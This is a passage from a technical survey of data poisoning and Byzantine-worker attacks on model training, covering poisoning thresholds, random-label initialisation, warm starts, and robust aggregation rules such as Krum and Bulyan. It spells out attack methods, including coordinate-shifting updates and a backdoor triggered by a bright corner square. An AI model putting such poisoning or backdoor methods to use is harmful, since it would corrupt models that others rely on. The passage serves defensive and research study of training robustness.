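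Lu and colleagues consider a loss that is zero for every correctly classified example and positive for every misclassified one. Under this loss, an attacker can keep training at any linear model that classifies all the clean training examples correctly, with any amount of poison. If the model misclassifies even one clean example, no amount of poison is enough, because misclassified examples, clean or poisoned, always push the weights towards zero, and correctly classified ones have no effect. Lu and colleagues say that this loss may not be sensible in practice. An attacker who faced it could choose only among models that fit the clean data, but when there are more parameters than examples, some of those models can have a very high test error.

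For neural networks, a version of the threshold applies to the weights of the last layer. Meeting it is necessary but not sufficient, since the poison also has to balance the gradients of all the earlier layers.

### Accuracy lost with 3% poison

Lu and colleagues tested these ideas on image classifiers. The attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, and the defender then trains a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. In the 2022 attacks, the attacker chooses poison that raises the loss on held-out data after training. In the 2023 attacks, the attacker first chooses a bad model and then looks for poison that would keep training at that model. The table shows the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the poison equals 3% of the clean data. The target is the bad model chosen in the 2023 attacks, and τ is the estimated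 ratio of poisoned to clean examples needed to keep training there.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Loss, 2022 attack | Loss, 2023 attack | Loss at the target | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 70.9 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 20.0 | 2.48 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
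| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 21.7 | 1.29 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 1.08 |

The values of τ come from the formula for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found to be the better guide in practice. The threshold they can prove for these tasks is about four times smaller for ten classes and about 11 times smaller for TinyImageNet, but it is still at least 0.1 in every row, more than three times the budget. Training therefore cannot have ended exactly at any of the targets, but it often ended at a model whose test accuracy was a good part of the way to the target's.

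Logistic regression suffered most in the 2023 attack. Lu (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, describes neural networks as significantly more robust to such attacks than linear models. The gap between the 2022 and 2023 columns suggests some caution about this, since the networks stayed the same and only the attacks improved. The choice of target matters too. Halving the target's weights leaves its accuracy unchanged but lowers τ. When Lu and colleagues did this, the accuracy loss at 3% poison rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 9.3 for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 12.0 for the convolutional one.

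The attacks in the table could give poisoned images pixel values outside the normal range. When the attacks had to stay within that range, the losses on MNIST at 3% poison fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the fully connected network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. The 2022 paper found that two older attacks on a subset of MNIST became less effective as the training set grew, even with the poison fixed at 3%.

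Lu and colleagues also ran the 2023 attack against Sever on neural networks, which the original Sever experiments did not include. They used a version of Sever that removes as many examples as the attacker added. Without the limit on pixel values, Sever reduced the loss from 6.1 to 3.2 points for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 5.6 for the convolutional one. With the limit, which makes poisoned images look more like clean ones, the attack did less damage, but Sever removed a smaller share of it, reducing the loss from 3.3 to 2.3 points and from 5.9 to 4.4.

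These losses are far smaller than the 69-point gap between the two SVHN networks. Either 3% poison is too little to bring a network to a minimum that bad, or the attacks were not designed to reach one. The targets in the table have a substantial clean gradient, so the attacks used much of their poison budget to cancel it. An attack aimed at a bad minimum of the clean loss would have no such gradient to cancel at its target, but it would still have to steer training there from a random start, with the same small budget and with poison that gets past a filter.

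## Training on random labels first, then on clean data

Huang and colleagues reached their bad minima by keeping poison in the loss for the whole of training. Training can also end at a bad minimum when its last phase uses only clean data and exact gradients. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed this by training networks on random labels first and on the true labels afterwards. (They are a different team from Liu, Sun and colleagues, whose filter for corrupted labels came up earlier.)

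### Two phases of training

The first phase relies on a result from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016): image networks can fit a training set whose labels are all random. Their test error on CIFAR-10 is then about 90%, the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues used this to produce a bad set of starting weights:

1. Make R copies of every training image and set a random N% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
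2. Give every copy a label drawn uniformly at random.
3. Train the network on these copies from a random start, until it fits them all or stops improving.

The second phase starts from those weights and trains on the original images with their true labels. The comparison runs use the same training from an ordinary random start. The experiments covered four architectures (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40) and four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet), with five random seeds each. The step size followed a standard schedule, which for CIFAR started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 and then 0.001 over 350 epochs (passes through the data).

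Plain SGD here means SGD without data augmentation, ℓ2 regularisation or momentum. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped images. ℓ2 regularisation is the same as weight decay under SGD. Momentum adds 0.9 times the previous update to each new one. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every combination. Training accuracy rounds to 100% in all 16 cases.

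| Second phase | Random start | Random-label start | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| ℓ2 | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and ℓ2 | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

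Plain SGD reaches a test error of 44% when it starts from the weights trained on random labels, and about 15% when it starts from a random initialization. Across all the experiments, accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100, by up to 40%, while DenseNet-40 lost comparatively little. Making more randomly labelled copies in the first phase worsened plain SGD's result, quickly at first and then more slowly, but had no effect on training with all three additions.

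The second phase has no attacker, so the estimation error b is zero and a better gradient estimator could not have helped. The clean test error can still be high because a low training loss does not imply a low population loss.

### Why plain SGD stops at a poor model

Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training on clean data, as the distance between the initial and final weights divided by the norm of the final weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, this relative distance was 0.95 from a random start and 0.21 from the random-label start, so fitting the true labels from the random-label start took only a small change in the weights. The other architectures gave similar results, with somewhat longer distances for DenseNet-40.

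In a toy example, the data are two well-separated clouds of 50 points each in the plane, one per class. A small ReLU network trained on the true labels from a random start draws a boundary midway between the clouds. Trained on random labels, it draws a very convoluted boundary that separates individual points. When training then continues on the true labels, the network soon classifies every point correctly after a small correction, but the boundary is still convoluted and passes close to many of the points. Once every point is classified correctly, the clean gradient is small, so further training does little to simplify the boundary.

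The image networks were consistent with this picture. Networks trained first on random labels and then on clean data with plain SGD lost more accuracy under small deliberate changes to the input images than networks trained from a random start, which suggests that their boundaries were closer to the images.

### Why regularisation works where the clean loss is flat

Among models that fit all the training examples, the clean loss barely distinguishes a simple boundary from a convoluted one. An ℓ2 penalty still does, because its gradient is proportional to the weights themselves and vanishes only when they are zero. With penalty strength λ, a step of plain SGD becomes

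w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)).

If the clean gradient is zero along some direction, weight decay shrinks the weights along it by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 on CIFAR. With a step size of 0.1 and 391 steps per epoch, the component of the weights along that direction shrinks to about a nineteenth of its size in 150 epochs.

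In the two-weight example, the poison had pushed w₂ to 9.5 and the test error to 45.8%, and removing the poison left w₂ where it was. If the defender then trained for 150 such epochs with this penalty, w₂ would fall to about 0.5 and the test error to about 2%. The version with barriers would not recover. Near the bad minimum at w₂ = 2π, the penalty's gradient is only about 0.003, while the opposing clean gradient reaches 0.05. w₂ would settle at about 6.22, with a test error still above 43%. A small penalty can therefore undo drift along a flat direction, but it can't move a model over a barrier where the clean gradient is much larger than the penalty's.

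Data augmentation can instead make the clean gradient large again at weights where the original images gave almost none. A network that classifies only a small region around each training image correctly may misclassify the same image shifted by a few pixels, and training on the shifted versions then produces a large gradient. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation changes the loss far from its minima and makes good models easier to find, though they leave the exact mechanism open.

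### Momentum and the effective step size

Momentum is not a regulariser in the usual sense, but it closed almost the whole gap on its own. According to the text accompanying the table, each addition is insufficient when used alone. This fits augmentation and ℓ2 but not momentum, which left a gap of 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. With a momentum of 0.9, each gradient contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much to the weights as in plain SGD, if successive gradients are similar. Momentum may therefore have helped mainly by making the steps larger.

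Liu and colleagues acknowledge that plain SGD could also escape a bad initialisation with an unusually large step size or a schedule that raises the step size again. They used standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularisation.

The ℓ2 penalty may also work partly through the step size. With all three additions, the relative distance from the random-label start was 12.4. By the triangle inequality, the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of this distance is shrinkage. For weights just before a normalisation layer, the gradient grows as the weights shrink, so the effective step size, η/‖w‖², is what matters. Shrinking such weights by a factor of 11 multiplies it by about 120.

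The experiments are therefore good evidence that the usual training recipe recovers from this kind of initialisation, but weaker evidence that it does so because regularisation favours simple models.

### What the attacker controlled

Viewed as an attack, the first phase is far stronger than the strong contamination model allows. All its labels are random, so the contamination fraction is 100%, and the attacker sets every weight at the start of the second phase. But he can construct the bad starting weights from the images alone, without knowing the true labels.

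The clean gradient is also large at the moment of the switch. A network that has fitted random labels from ten classes should misclassify about nine in ten of the training images, so its clean training loss is at least 0.9 × 0.693, or about 0.62. An attacker limited to a small estimation error b could not have held the model at weights with such a large clean gradient. The experiment therefore does not show whether a small fraction of poison can bring a network to such weights, and an attacker who corrupts gradients for only part of training has less control than the one in this experiment. The experiment does establish path dependence. With the same clean data and optimiser, the final test accuracy depended on where training began, and 350 epochs of clean data did not remove the difference.

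The closest practical case is probably a defender who downloads a network from someone else and continues to train it on trusted data.

### Damage from milder starts

Starting on blurred images with correct labels can also raise the final test error. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final test error was up to three times as high as without it. A 40-epoch period of blur raised the error most when it began around epoch 30, and little or not at all when it began late. These networks used weight decay throughout, so regularisation did not repair this damage as well as it repaired the damage from starting on random labels.

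The type of corruption mattered more than its severity. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Swapping the class labels consistently, such as labelling every cat a dog, did no lasting harm. The network can undo a consistent swap in its last layer, but it has to memorise the images to fit a separate random label for each one.

Achille and colleagues doubt that the networks first trained on blurred images simply start near a bad minimum. They argue that each network would then either end there or escape completely, but final accuracy fell smoothly as the blur lasted longer. A landscape with many minima of slightly different quality could also produce a smooth decline, so their objection mainly applies to a landscape with only one bad minimum.

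Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on different images. The second phase was often faster than training from a random start, because the early layers had already adapted to the statistics of the images. In less favourable settings, many ReLU units in the later layers became inactive after the switch and stayed that way, which slowed training. Wider networks were less affected. In the two main examples with real labels, final test accuracy was lower than from a random start, whether the second phase was faster or slower.

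### Warm starts on correct data

Even training first on clean data can lower test accuracy. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 to convergence on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, then on all of it. This warm-started network reached 51.7% test accuracy, compared with 56.2% for one trained on all the data from a random start. With the Adam optimiser, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Training accuracy was equally high in both cases. Warm-starting logistic regression, which has a convex loss, lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point, as one would expect if the effect depends on which of many minima training reaches.

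These results also suggest that regularisation doesn't always repair a bad start. Ash and Adams tried ℓ2 penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the warm-started network was worse at every strength, by four to nine points. Their step size of 0.001 was a hundredth of the initial step size in the random-label experiments, and a smaller step size weakens the effect of a penalty. With λ = 0.001, a weight with no data gradient needs about a million steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. But even λ = 0.1, which shrinks it 100 times faster, left a gap of nearly nine points, so a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that ℓ2 penalties closed the gap in most small networks but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16.

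Sever retrains after each round of filtering. Its theorem holds whether the learner starts from scratch or continues from the previous round's weights, because the learner reaches a γ-stationary point either way. Continuing could save time, but the warm-start results suggest it would reduce accuracy, and the random-label results suggest it could preserve damage from poison the filter has already removed.

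Continuing training could also mislead a filter that discards examples with unusual gradients. In warm-started networks, new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted. If the fitted examples include poison and the new ones are clean, the filter could discard the clean ones.

### Repairing a bad start

Ash and Adams found step sizes and batch sizes at which warm-started networks matched freshly initialized ones, but training them took about as long as training from scratch. The networks' final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so these settings seem to have worked by erasing the effects of the first training phase.

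Ash and Adams's shrink and perturb method multiplies every weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. In a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation, shrinking leaves every predicted class unchanged. With a factor of 0.6 and three layers, the outputs shrink to 0.6³, or about 22%, of their former size. The network becomes less confident, so its loss and usually its gradient rise, even on images that it already fits. When new images arrived in batches, the method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time. Ash and Adams did not test it on a network first trained on poisoned data, where a defender may not want to preserve the predictions.

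Later experiments suggest that the shrinking step size explains much of the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur and warm-start experiments on ResNet-18 with a step size that fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs, the step size is about 70 times smaller than at the start, so the weights of a network first trained on clean data at that point can hardly change. Resetting the step size to its initial value when the clean data arrived removed the warm-start gap and most of the gap due to blur. Pawlak concludes that the damage is more reversible than Achille and colleagues had suggested. However, when only some classes had corrupted images in the first phase, the network later confused those classes with the others even if its overall accuracy was high. This damage was harder to detect, and changing the step size did less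 to repair it.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, obtained a similar repair by raising the effective step size. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. When they raised the step size again for the second phase and also kept the weights from growing, the final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first dataset. The same schedule worked less well when they did not limit weight growth. But a large step does not guarantee a good minimum. In modular arithmetic, a transformer with normalisation layers still failed to generalise at a high effective step size until they added a penalty on the scale of those layers.

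These repairs have more to work with when the clean gradient is not zero. At a minimum where every clean example has zero loss, every example's gradient is also zero, so plain SGD stays put however small its batches are. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analyse a way out for squared-error losses. At every step, the trainer adds fresh random noise of size σ to the labels, which makes the model move even when it fits the data perfectly. They prove that training then comes close to a stationary point of

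L(w) + (ησ²/B) · R(w),

where B is the batch size and R penalises sharp minima. For small step sizes, R is about a quarter of the sum of the loss's curvatures. The result requires a start close to a minimum with almost zero loss, which is where a successful poisoning attack would leave the model. But the guarantee is again one of stationarity, this time for the loss plus the penalty, and nothing in it ensures that the penalty ends up low.

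### Loss of plasticity over long training

Researchers now often treat warm starts and critical periods as loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time becomes worse at learning from new data. *FIRE* (2026) notes that plasticity loss affects performance on unseen data as well as the ability to fit the training data. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the problem is smaller when the data change gradually. The switch from random to true labels is about as abrupt as possible, which may be one reason it did so much damage.

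Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The models trained repeatedly on eight languages in turn, and after each cycle a copy trained briefly on Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than they had at their best. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. It also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant. It occurred despite weight decay throughout training and a step-size warm-up that restarted with every language. But the largest model first improved by more than 1.5% on the measure of learning Vietnamese, and the study measured how fast models learned, not how they performed after training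 to convergence on the new data.

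## Robust aggregation that converges to a poor model

An attacker who controls some of the machines in distributed training can push the weights while training runs, rather than choosing the starting weights as in the random-label experiments. El Mhamdi and colleagues did this in 2018 against provably convergent rules for combining gradients, and the networks often ended up useless.

### Byzantine workers and the resilience condition

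In the usual set-up, a server holds the model and combines the gradients from n workers into one update at each step. Of these workers, f are Byzantine, and the attacker controlling them can make them send any vectors. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume the attacker sees every honest gradient before choosing what to send, but cannot alter the server or impersonate honest workers.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear combination of the workers' vectors, including an average of their gradients, tolerates even one Byzantine worker. To make the sum equal U, a Byzantine worker whose vector has weight c subtracts the honest workers' contribution from U, divides by c and sends the result.

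Their alternative, Krum, scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. GeoMed picks the submitted gradient with the smallest total distance to the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues also attacked a third rule, Brute, which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together. Brute searches all subsets of that size, so it is practical only for about a dozen workers.

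The convergence proofs rest on a condition called Byzantine resilience. Let G be the true gradient and F the server's aggregate. The condition has two parts:

1. ⟨E[F], G⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖G‖² > 0 for some angle α below 90°.
2. The second to fourth moments of ‖F‖ are bounded by combinations of the moments of the honest gradients.

The first part holds whenever the expected aggregate lies within ‖G‖ sin α of G, and therefore within an angle α of it. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) restates the result that if the condition holds throughout training, the gradients converge to zero with probability one. Like Sever's conclusion, this does not determine how low the loss is at the end of training.

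The condition is also hard to satisfy near the end of training. In the resilience proof for Brute, (n − f)‖G‖ must exceed 2f times the expected distance between two honest gradients. With 11 workers, five of them Byzantine, ‖G‖ must exceed about 1.67 times that distance. But ‖G‖ goes to zero near a stationary point, so the assumption fails there unless the noise in the honest gradients vanishes too. By the drift rule, the attacker also controls the direction of the update there. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, complain more generally that the field relies on assumptions that training often violates.

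### A large error in one coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that robust aggregation rules leave an attacker considerable freedom to manipulate training even when the rules' proofs apply. A distance-based rule cannot distinguish a small difference in every coordinate from a large difference in one.

Suppose that honest gradients vary independently around their mean with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2ds², and the squared distance from an honest gradient to the mean is about ds². An attacker who starts from the mean can therefore add an error of about s√d to one coordinate before the resulting vector is as far from the honest gradients as they are from each other. This error is about 283 standard deviations for the MNIST network in the experiments, which has about 80,000 parameters, and about 1,000 for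 the CIFAR-10 network, which has about a million.

Krum allows an even larger error, because the Byzantine workers all send the same vector. With 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its 28 nearest neighbours. For a Byzantine vector, 26 of these squared distances are zero, while for an honest gradient all 28 are about 2ds². The Byzantine vector has the lower score until its error reaches about 5.2·s√d, or nearly 1,500 standard deviations on the MNIST network.

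The resilience condition permits this kind of error because it limits the error's total size, not how the error is distributed across coordinates. With α = 30°, the expected aggregate may differ from G by half of G's norm. If G is spread evenly over 80,000 coordinates, an error of that size in one coordinate is 141 times as large as a typical entry of G. An error orthogonal to G does not change the inner product in the first part of the condition, so only the second part limits it.

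### The attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues had every Byzantine worker send the mean of the honest gradients, with one coordinate shifted as far as possible while the aggregation rule would still select the result. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, they stopped the attack after 50 epochs, but the models trained with Krum and GeoMed stayed ineffective for at least another 950. The model trained with Brute, which they tested with six honest and five Byzantine workers, recovered.

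An epoch in that paper appears to be a single update, not a pass through the data. Krum uses one worker's batch of 83 images at each step, so 950 updates cover about 79,000 images, or 1.3 passes through MNIST. The models might have recovered with longer training. Still, networks trained on honest gradients alone learned the task well in the same number of updates, and the step size fell only from 1 to about 0.91. The runs used weight decay, but at 0.0001 it would shrink an unused weight by less than 20% over 950 updates.

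If s were 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, an error of 1,500 standard deviations at a step size of about 1 would move the attacked weight by 1.5 per update, or 75 over 50 updates. This network's first-layer weights start at around 0.05 in size.

The attack ran throughout training on CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers. After 1,000 epochs, Krum's accuracy was down by 33%, GeoMed had produced no useful model, and only Brute had preserved its accuracy. Brute also failed when the initial step size was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

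These results do not contradict the convergence proofs, as El Mhamdi and colleagues point out. They plot only test accuracy, however, so we can't tell how small the gradient was when the runs ended, or what the training loss was. The training loss was probably high, because the attack did not train the network on wrong labels and 1,000 updates leave little time to memorise the training set. If so, the failed step is inferring a low training loss from a small gradient.

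### Bulyan

The defence they propose, Bulyan, adds a second stage to a rule such as Krum:

1. Apply the rule repeatedly, each time removing the selected gradient from the pool, until n − 2f gradients have been selected.
2. In each coordinate separately, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so at most just under a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. With 39 workers and f = 9, it selects 21 gradients and averages only three values in each coordinate.

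The second stage removes any single huge entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of the aggregate differs from an honest worker's by an amount of order 1/√d times the total noise. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, as their proof assumes, this difference is of order s, compared with s√d for the older rules.

With 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers, the attack did not affect Bulyan on either dataset, and on MNIST Bulyan matched averaging only the honest gradients. Krum and GeoMed failed on MNIST with an initial step size of 1. They withstood the attack with a step size of 0.2 but learned slowly. We would expect this from the drift rule.

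However, Bulyan has the same convergence guarantee as the rules that failed, which is that the model almost surely converges to a region where the gradient is zero. El Mhamdi and colleagues derive this corollary from the same resilience condition and the same proposition by Blanchard and colleagues. The corollary does not distinguish Bulyan's good MNIST model from Krum's bad one. The bound on each coordinate does distinguish the two rules, but it applies to a single update and implies nothing about where a sequence of updates ends.

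### Small errors in every coordinate

The total error can be large even when the error in each coordinate is bounded. An error of s in each of a million coordinates has a norm of 1,000·s. Sever's error term is of order σ√ε and does not grow with the dimension d, so in the same setting, ignoring its constant, it would stay below s for small ε.

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits the variation among honest gradients. The Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate, using only their own data if necessary, and all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. The attacker chooses z by calculating how many honest workers must lie further out for the shifted value to be the median. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, two honest workers must lie beyond it, which gives z of about 1.75. Krum tends to select the shifted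 vector because it is no further from the honest gradients than they are from each other.

They used the same two network architectures as the Bulyan experiments. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers Byzantine and z = 1, Bulyan's accuracy dropped by 52%. The drops must be relative, since the network reached only 59.6% without an attack. The table converts them to accuracies. It also includes a second attack, with 24% Byzantine workers and z = 0.2, which trains the network to put any image with a bright 5 × 5 square in one corner in a fixed class.

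| Rule | Accuracy after the first attack | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Images with the square assigned to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | about 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, but an attacker who knew that the server used averaging could destroy the model with one huge vector. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean, although its second stage is close to a trimmed mean. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to the smaller pool of vectors that Bulyan's first stage leaves. On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers were Byzantine, and the first stage reduces the pool to 27 vectors, up to 12 of which can be Byzantine.

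Bulyan is still a common baseline, for example in *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), but its record since 2018 is mixed. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) found that it depends heavily on knowing the number of attackers. When f, the assumed number of attackers, was set to 1 and there were more, Bulyan did about as well as no defence against one attack that sent random weights, and simple medians sometimes beat it. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that Bulyan needs at least seven members to tolerate one bad one, while hospitals training a model together often form networks of four or six. In one CIFAR-10 setting in *LiBRA* (2026), a backdoor triggered by a single pixel succeeded 52.8% of the time against Bulyan and 10.2% of the time against a variant that compared the models' outputs instead of their parameters, although no other setting showed such a contrast.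 In the same experiments, every rule that selects among updates had lower median accuracy than undefended averaging because these rules discard honest updates.

Newer defences try to reduce s, since every attack in this section hides within the spread of the honest gradients. In the framework from Farhadkhani and colleagues, each worker sends a running average of its gradients (momentum), which smooths out the noise between steps. The library *ByzFL* (2025) includes several methods that make the workers' vectors more alike before the robust rule is applied. One of them, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each vector with the average of its closest neighbours. These methods limit what an attacker can do at each step, but the general theorem from Farhadkhani and colleagues again covers convergence, not test error.

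### Uniform stability and the generalisation gap

These attacks mostly concern the first inference, from a small gradient to a low training loss. Misbehaving workers can also weaken the second, from a low training loss to a low population loss, and Boudou and colleagues measure this effect using uniform stability, introduced earlier. Let δ be the most that replacing one honest training example can raise the expected loss on any example.

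The expected generalisation gap is at most δ. Let z₁ be a training example and z a fresh example from the same distribution, and suppose a second model is trained with z in place of z₁. The first model was not trained on z, so its loss on z measures its performance on fresh data. The second model was trained on z, and because z and z₁ are interchangeable, its expected loss on z equals the first model's expected loss on z₁. The expected gap between fresh loss and training loss is therefore the expected difference between the two models' losses on z, which stability limits to δ.

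Boudou and colleagues first consider convex losses. Suppose that every honest worker has m examples, that no example's gradient has norm above C, and that training takes T steps of size η. If f of the n workers have poisoned data, then

δ ≤ 2ηC²T · [ f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ].

Only the second term in the brackets remains when no worker is poisoned. The first term is f·m times as large. With 500 examples per worker, a single poisoned worker makes the bracket 501 times as large as the second term alone. Collecting more examples per worker does not reduce the first term.

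Under Byzantine failures, √κ replaces the term f/(n − f) that applies under poisoning. The aggregation rule's squared error is at most κ times the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction, so √κ corresponds to the √ε in Sever's bound. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), so √κ is at least the √(f/(n − 2f)) in the lower bound reported earlier. That lower bound is for a rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that vary least. With 15 workers, five of them bad, f/(n − f) is 0.5 and the smallest possible √κ is 1. With seven bad workers, they are 0.88 and 2.65.

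### How one example can change the whole run

In the proofs, the instability comes from how SMEA selects which gradients to average. One example has three workers, one of them poisoned, and a loss with constant gradients. The workers' gradients are 0, −C and slightly less than C. SMEA averages the two closest values, which are the first and the third, so the weight moves down at every step. Changing one of the first worker's m examples can make that worker's gradient −C/m. The closest pair is then the first and the second, so the weight moves up at every step instead. With plain averaging, the same change would alter the update by only C/(3m).

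In the lower-bound construction, Byzantine workers also watch the messages and send a different vector as soon as they detect that an honest example has changed. Boudou and colleagues suggest requiring cryptographic proofs that each worker computed its update from data it had committed to beforehand, which would limit Byzantine workers to data poisoning.

When fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, the difference between Byzantine and poisoning attacks may be small. For Byzantine attacks, Boudou and colleagues prove a lower bound of order f/(n − 2f), which is less than twice f/(n − f) in this range, and conjecture that it cannot be improved for gradient descent with SMEA. In a numerical test with 15 workers and five steps, a Byzantine attack still produced a clearly larger generalisation gap than the worst poisoning attack at every f from 1 to 7.

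Stability can also greatly overstate the gap. In the example that Boudou and colleagues use to prove that Byzantine workers hurt generalisation more, the generalisation gap is δ/(4(n − f)), or δ/40 with ten honest workers.

### Nonconvex losses

For nonconvex losses, Boudou and colleagues have only upper bounds, and only for stochastic gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent has no useful guarantee of this kind, because the changed example affects every step. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds a constant ℓ, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and that the step size at step t is at most c/(Lt). Under data poisoning with SMEA, it gives

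δ ≤ 2 · (2C²/L)^(1/(c+1)) · [ f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ]^(1/(c+1)) · (ℓT/m)^(c/(c+1)).

Under Byzantine failures, √κ again replaces f/(n − f). Both results are upper bounds, so the difference between them does not prove that Byzantine workers do more harm in the nonconvex case.

With C, L, ℓ and c set to 1 and 100 workers holding 500 examples each, the bound is 0.28 after 500 steps if one worker is poisoned. It exceeds 1, the largest value the loss can take, after about 6,200 steps, or about 12 passes through each worker's data. If that worker is Byzantine instead, and κ is as small as possible, the bound exceeds 1 after about 620 steps.

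The required step size makes the guarantee weaker than these figures suggest. With c = L = 1, the step sizes over 6,200 steps sum to only about 9.3, so the weights can move at most about 9.3 units if no update has norm above 1. In the two-weight example, the step sizes summed to 300. A schedule that shrinks this fast limits how far the attacker can move the weights, but it also limits how far the model can move towards a good solution.

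### Stable models with a high loss

A stable learner can still have a high training loss. A learner that always returns the initial weights has δ = 0 and therefore an expected generalisation gap of zero. If it gives each of ten classes equal probability, its training and population losses are both ln 10, or about 2.3. In the model that predicts uv·x, a defence that lets the attacker hold u and v at zero also has no generalisation gap, because the loss there is 0.5 on every example. The ineffective MNIST models under Krum and GeoMed probably had a small gap too, if they did as badly on the training images as on the test images.

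A bound on the population loss therefore needs a bound on the optimisation gap as well. Boudou and colleagues obtain both for strongly convex losses. With data poisoning and SMEA, the expected population loss exceeds its minimum by at most order

(C²/μ) · [ f/(n − 2f) + 1/((n − 2f)m) ],

where μ is the strength of the convexity. For Byzantine workers, they note that their stability bound would survive if gradient domination, the property that rules out bad stationary points, replaced strong convexity. Without one of these assumptions, the nonconvex theorem limits how much worse the model does on fresh data than on its training data, and the convergence theorems for Krum and Bulyan promise only that the gradient there is zero.

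## Overparameterised networks trained on corrupted labels

Foster et al. and Boudou et al. both use gradient domination, a property that rules out bad stationary points. Very wide networks have this property near a random initialisation, so a small clean gradient implies a low clean training loss. But the same theory shows that these networks can fit any labels, including an attacker's. Results on clean test error need further assumptions about the data and the attack.

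### Gradient domination

A loss L satisfies gradient domination, or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, with constant μ > 0 if

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ · (L(w) − L_min)

at every w in some region, where L_min is the smallest possible loss. At a γ-stationary point in that region, the optimisation gap is therefore at most γ²/(2μ). This is the bound for strongly convex losses, without the convexity.

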